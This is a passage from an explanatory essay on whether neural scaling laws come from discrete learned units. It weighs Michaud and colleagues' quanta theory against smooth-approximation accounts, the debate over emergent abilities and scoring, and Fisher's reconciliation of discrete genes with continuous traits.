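This formula does not include the rule frequencies. The researchers varied the frequencies of the bottom-level rules from equal to so unequal that only one was used. The loss of four-layer transformers fell at the same asymptotic rate in every case, though the frequencies changed the floor of the loss and the detailed shape of the curve. The frequencies set the exponent only in a grammar with a single level, where the network can do no better than memorise each combination.

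This theory still uses discrete units, since it assumes that a network learns each rule once there is enough data to detect it. But it drops the original theory's link between the exponent and how often rules occur in the data. Frequency alone cannot predict the exponent, even if use frequency means the share of tokens on which a unit affects the loss, which does shrink at deeper levels. Deeper levels leave weaker signals in the data, so the data needed grows 64-fold per level while the excess loss shrinks only fourfold. The formula does not predict the exponent for language models either, because real text lacks the fixed tree of this grammar.

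### Which predictions survive

The theory of Michaud and colleagues makes three separate predictions, which hold to different degrees: that the loss follows a power law, that the power law's exponent matches the one in the units' use frequencies, and that an ability appears when the model learns the unit behind it.

| How tokens depend on units | Power law in the number of units or amount of data | Exponent matches use frequencies | When a token's prediction improves |
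|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Yes | Yes | When the model learns that unit |
| Additive | Yes | Yes, if effects do not vary with rank | A little with each unit |
| Joint, independent draws | Approximately, over limited ranges | No, the exponent is lower until $mt$ is small | When the model learns the rarest unit |
| Redundant, independent draws | Yes | No, it is $m$ times as large | When the model learns the most common unit |
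| Joint, units in a tree | Yes | Yes | When the model learns the most specialised unit |
| Levels of a grammar (next symbol) | Yes | No, the hierarchy sets it | As the model reconstructs each level |

The power law is the most robust of the three. The match between exponents could hold for tokens that depend on several units, but only if those units have similar effects and either add up or build on one another in the right way.

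Assigning one unit to each token affects forecasts of abilities most. In the joint example with $\alpha = 0.083$, about one token in 90 million needs exactly the units ranked fifth to ninth. If this combination were a single unit with that frequency, it would rank around two-millionth, so a model would learn it very late. But if the model can combine units without further training, it will solve these tokens as soon as it learns the ninth unit. To forecast an ability, researchers would therefore have to know which units it requires, because the ability's frequency could be badly misleading.

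Networks may also need training to combine units, in addition to learning each one. In the compositional parity task, 13 of the 40 networks failed to learn the combined task even though their training data included all the parts. The order of learning is also not entirely fixed, since in the networks Ren and colleagues studied, it depends partly on how close the starting weights happen to be to each feature.

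*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports some success at predicting, without frequencies, how models learn composite tasks. The researchers extracted a vector for each task from the model's internal activity, then predicted accuracy on a composite task throughout training from accuracy on tasks with similar vectors. The average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so accuracy on the parts did not reliably show when a model could combine them. The method also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a model acquired an ability but cannot forecast one that no model yet has.

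## Whether "many units" explains smooth improvement or protects the theory from it

The claim that most tokens depend on several units describes how predictions seem to work, but it also protects the theory from smooth loss curves that would otherwise count against it. A critic can fairly ask whether anyone would make the claim if they didn't need to explain those curves.

### The objection, premise by premise

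1. If each token depends on one unit, its loss should fall in one sharp drop.
2. On most tokens, the loss falls gradually or at several model sizes.
3. Calling those tokens multi-unit restores agreement between the theory and the curves.
4. With enough units, the theory can match any falling curve.
5. The theory therefore predicts nothing about the shape of a token's loss curve.

With enough units per token, the theory doesn't rule out any loss curve. A falling Pythia curve has seven points, so six drops of the right sizes reproduce it exactly. Finer measurements don't help much, because a staircase of twenty equal drops stays within 0.1 bits of any smooth fall from 5 bits to 1. The theory can also fit a rising curve if it allows units that raise the loss on some tokens, like those in the mixed NAND case. If a curve has one clean drop, the token may depend on one unit or on several jointly.

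The premise that most curves are gradual is less secure. Wang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view from Michaud and colleagues, and if they are right, fewer gradual curves need explaining. But they fitted a single S-shaped drop to each token, and such a drop can be so broad that it differs little from gradual improvement. They do not report how well a single drop fits individual tokens, so the dispute remains open.

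In 2023, Michaud and colleagues wrote that their "riskiest assumption" was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and allowed that a smooth process might explain scaling more simply than a large number of hidden units. In a 2026 essay, Michaud compares relying on hidden units to adding epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used in their models of planetary motion. Enough circles can reproduce almost any path, so a good match is poor evidence that the circles exist. Michaud also concedes that no clean experiment would falsify the hypothesis.

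An assumption that saves a theory is still legitimate if it has consequences elsewhere. This one does if many tokens share the same units, because the drops on different tokens then have to line up in time. Suppose researchers have 10,000 token curves with 200 points each. Fitting a separate staircase to every token takes up to 199 drop sizes per token, or about two million numbers. If the tokens instead share 100 units, and each token depends on five, the fit needs 100 learning times, plus five choices of unit and five drop sizes for each token. That is about 100,000 numbers, few enough that the fit could easily fail.

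Minniti and colleagues have so far come closest to such a fit, with the 13 units they recovered from their number-naming model. Those units did not explain all of the variation in how training helped each prediction. Number names also follow a short, known procedure, so it is unclear whether a shared set of units would fit the curves for ordinary text.

### Learning as gradual approximation

One rival account, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, does not need units. It assumes that inputs are represented with many dimensions but lie near a surface with far fewer, called the data manifold. (The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a one-dimensional manifold.) The network has to approximate a smooth function on this surface.

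Imagine that a network with $N$ weights divides the surface into a number of patches proportional to $N$ and uses a simple linear rule on each. If the surface has $d$ dimensions, the width of a patch is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a linear rule grows with the square of the width, and the excess loss grows with the square of the error, so

$$L - L_\infty \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}.$$

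A surface with about 48 dimensions would give the Pythia exponent of 0.083.

On this account, every token's loss improves a little as the patches shrink, so only abrupt curves need a special explanation. In its simplest version, the account also implies that each token's loss should roughly follow a power law. Wang and colleagues considered and rejected this possibility because the curves they examined stayed on a plateau, fell and then levelled off. They relied on representative curves and did not compare the two shapes token by token, so their evidence counts against the simplest version but does not rule out the idea.

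*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), by Ari Brill, derives both accounts from one model of data, based on percolation theory, which physicists use to study random connections. In the model, neighbouring data points have a fixed chance of being linked. Below a critical chance, the links form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster is a discrete subtask, much like a unit. Above the critical chance, one connected cluster dominates, and the neural network has to approximate a function on it, as Sharma and Kaplan suppose.

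Separate clusters do not guarantee sharp drops in loss, however. A model still has to approximate a function within each cluster, and if this approximation improves slowly enough, it sets the exponent of the scaling law even though the data come in discrete pieces. Under Brill's model, then, the units could be real and learning could still be gradual. In a summary of the paper, Brill reports tests on toy datasets from percolation simulations and leaves predictions about language models for later work.

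One way to tell the two regimes apart is to compare the exponents for model size and data. If approximation is the bottleneck, the loss falls with the same exponent in both. If the supply of clusters is the bottleneck, the exponents are $\alpha$ for model size and $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for data, as in the original theory of discrete units. In the parity task, where $\alpha = 0.4$, these are 0.4 and 0.29, a large difference. With the Pythia exponent they are 0.083 and 0.077, a difference that would be hard to detect even in much cleaner data than Michaud and colleagues had.

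The joint formula that Xu and colleagues fitted has the unequal exponents built in, and its good fit is mildly encouraging for the discrete theory. But they describe the way it combines model size and data as a smooth interpolation motivated by the theory, so its success at intermediate sizes does not test anything the theory strictly implies.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

The theory was also meant to explain why abilities appear suddenly, though some researchers doubt that they do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights.

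Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the scoring creates these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $q$, and only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent, its accuracy is $q^5$. As $q$ rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent.

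"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks by the number of wrong symbols, and performance then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that annotators had identified appeared under two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

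*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes this method. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is too low by 7,000. The survey also points out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent at four model sizes would fall below Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for a possible sudden ability. The arithmetic objection matters less for the question of units, since a model that gets three of four digits right has evidently learned something. The threshold is a more serious problem, because a strict criterion will yield few jumps whether or not they exist.

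A jump in a score for whole answers cannot support the theory, because $q^5$ produces one without any units. The theory is also compatible with a smooth score averaged over many problems, because the average of many sharp drops is smooth. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the theory could still be true, but it would lose one of the facts it was meant to explain.

### Two stages in multiple-choice questions

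Multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because the answer is usually a single symbol, so errors cannot compound over a long string. Wei and colleagues cite classification tasks as a reason to think that the lack of partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation" of abilities that appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer that choosing the top-ranked option is itself an all-or-nothing score. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the sudden improvements disappeared. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the models' training loss had fallen below it.

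It helps to split the probability of the right answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{any listed option}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{any listed option}).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is the sum of a part for each factor. Here is how the two could change on a question with four options:

| Stage | Probability of the right option | Probability of each wrong option | Loss (bits) |
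|---|---|---|---|
| Listed options not yet favored | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| All listed options favored equally | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.06 |
| Right option separates | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The first change reduces the loss by 4.58 bits but leaves the model's prediction split among four options. The model becomes confident in the right answer only after the second change, which reduces the loss by just 1.91 bits.

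Wei and colleagues, whose measurements Michaud's 2026 essay discusses, found that as models grow, the probability of all the listed answers rises first, and only later does the right answer become more likely than the others. The loss can therefore improve for a long time while accuracy stays near chance. A score that compares only the listed options would also stay flat during the first stage, even if it is continuous. That could account for the plateau on the exam questions, but not for the absence of a plateau in LaMDA.

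The pattern is what one would expect from two units, one that limits the answer to the listed options and another that selects the right one. Their effects on the loss would add up exactly, as in the French-capital example. But any probability can be split into two factors, whatever produced it, so the split is not evidence of two mechanisms. Each factor could also grow gradually, or one mechanism could affect the format of the answer first and its content later. The measured probabilities are averages over many questions, so they do not show whether the right option separates abruptly from the others on any single question.

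### What "discrete" can mean

Sparse parity is the theory's best case, because the loss on each subtask stays flat and then drops sharply. Boaz Barak and others (2022) showed that training gradually strengthens a network's connections to the relevant bits long before the loss falls, rather than finding those bits by random search.

A simplified calculation shows how steady growth can produce a sudden drop in loss. Suppose the answer is the parity of three bits, and each of the three connections has reached a share $w$ of its final strength. Parity requires all three bits, so let the signal be $w^3$. Suppose also that the network's best guess is right with probability $q = (1+w^3)/2$, and that the network assigns that guess exactly this probability. Its average loss is then $-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits.

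| Strength of each connection | Signal | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.512 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.729 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Halfway through, the loss has fallen by only about 0.01 bits. More than half of it disappears over the last tenth of the growth.

The reverse also happens, since POLCA found late changes hidden by smooth loss curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes using continuous internal measures instead of accuracy. Whether learning looks sudden depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

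The claim that units are discrete needs a more exact meaning. If it means that a mechanism forms all at once inside the network, the parity experiments refute it, even though Michaud and colleagues designed the parity task to illustrate the theory. If it means that the loss drops sharply once the mechanism is strong enough, parity fits well, but most tokens in real text may not. It could also mean that finished models nearly always either have a unit or lack it, however the unit formed. The scaling law for model size uses only this last sense, because it is based on the number of units in finished models.

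Michaud's 2026 essay has a fallback called the "weak quanta hypothesis", which claims less than the original. How much can the theory give up and still explain scaling? It can certainly do without the jumps. Suppose that each part of what a model learns lowers the loss gradually, and that a part with use frequency $p_k$ progresses at a rate proportional to $p_k$. Let $h$ be the share of its effect still missing. It falls from 1 to 0 in any shape, as long as it falls fast enough. After training for a time $t$, the remaining loss is

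$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto \sum_k p_k\,h(p_k t) .$$

If $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, replacing the sum by an integral and writing $u = p_k t$ gives

$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} \int_0^\infty h(u)\,u^{-1/(\alpha+1)}\,du .$$

The shape of $h$ affects only the integral, which is a constant, so the exponent is the same as for units that arrive in one jump. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, parts that improve exponentially leave about 11 per cent less excess loss late in training than parts that jump at $u = 1$, and the two curves are parallel on logarithmic axes.

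The power law is therefore not evidence for jumps. Gradual curves also do not count against a version of the theory without jumps, since that version never predicted sharp curves, but it is harder to distinguish from smooth approximation. It still makes the distinctive claim that the parts are separate, that many tokens share them, and that how often they are used determines when a model learns them. Minniti and colleagues keep the stricter version but leave open how far it applies to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

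### Fisher's genes and the missing breeding experiments

Biologists had a similar dispute in the early twentieth century. Some studied traits that vary continuously, such as height, while followers of Gregor Mendel studied clear-cut traits that seemed to depend on discrete factors. In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed that the two views were compatible. If many discrete genes each add a little to a person's height, heights in a population vary continuously. Michaud and colleagues reason in much the same way when they call gradual tokens polygenic.

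Fisher's explanation of height made predictions that do not depend on the number of genes, which helps answer the same objection, that enough genes can produce almost any smooth distribution. If the genes' effects simply add, people choose partners without regard to height, and the environment makes no difference, the correlation in height should be one half both between parent and child and between siblings. If some versions of a gene mask others, siblings should resemble each other more than they resemble their parents.

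Geneticists also had evidence for genes from traits other than height. Mendel's crosses of pea plants had produced clear-cut traits in a ratio of about three to one, and Bateson and Punnett's white-flowered peas had given a ratio of nine to seven. Fisher took a mechanism that breeders had already found in such traits and extended it to continuous traits.

The parity experiments are a poor substitute for Mendel's pea crosses because researchers built the parity tasks out of discrete parts, whereas nobody designed the peas to fit Mendel's theory. The mechanisms traced inside language models are better candidates because they come from ordinary training. But that work mostly shows that the mechanisms exist in a finished model, not that models learn each one as a whole.

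A closer counterpart to a breeding experiment would identify a mechanism by disabling parts of a model, without using the loss curves it is supposed to explain. Researchers would then train new models on data in which text that uses this mechanism is twice as common, and keep everything else as similar as possible. The accounts differ on what should happen to a token that uses the mechanism along with several others:

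| Account | Loss on the token during training | Losses across runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete units | One drop comes in about half the time, and the others barely move | A few separate values |
| Separate parts that improve gradually | One part of the fall happens about twice as fast, with no sharp edge | A continuous spread |
| Smooth approximation | The excess loss is about 6 per cent lower throughout, with no separate drop to move | A continuous spread |

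The halved times depend on the assumptions that learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency and that learning one mechanism does not speed up another. The 6 per cent figure comes from assuming that the error on a token scales with the amount of similar text according to the Pythia exponent, since $2^{-0.083}$ is about 0.94. The seed column applies the earlier test for separate clusters of losses to a mechanism that researchers have already identified by other means.

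In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues resumed training on their arithmetic task after shifting 10 percentage points of the sampling towards expressions that the network was about to learn. The network then reached a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times as fast, depending on the stage of training. The loss on individual answers dropped earlier, but the steepest part of each drop was about as steep as before. That fits the first row of the table better than the third, but each of these answers already had a single concentrated drop before the change in sampling.

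They also tried a version on real text, giving more weight to documents in which many tokens were due to be learned soon, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. Weighting documents by timing mixes together every mechanism due at that stage, so the result does not show whether a gradual token's loss has separate drops that can move independently.
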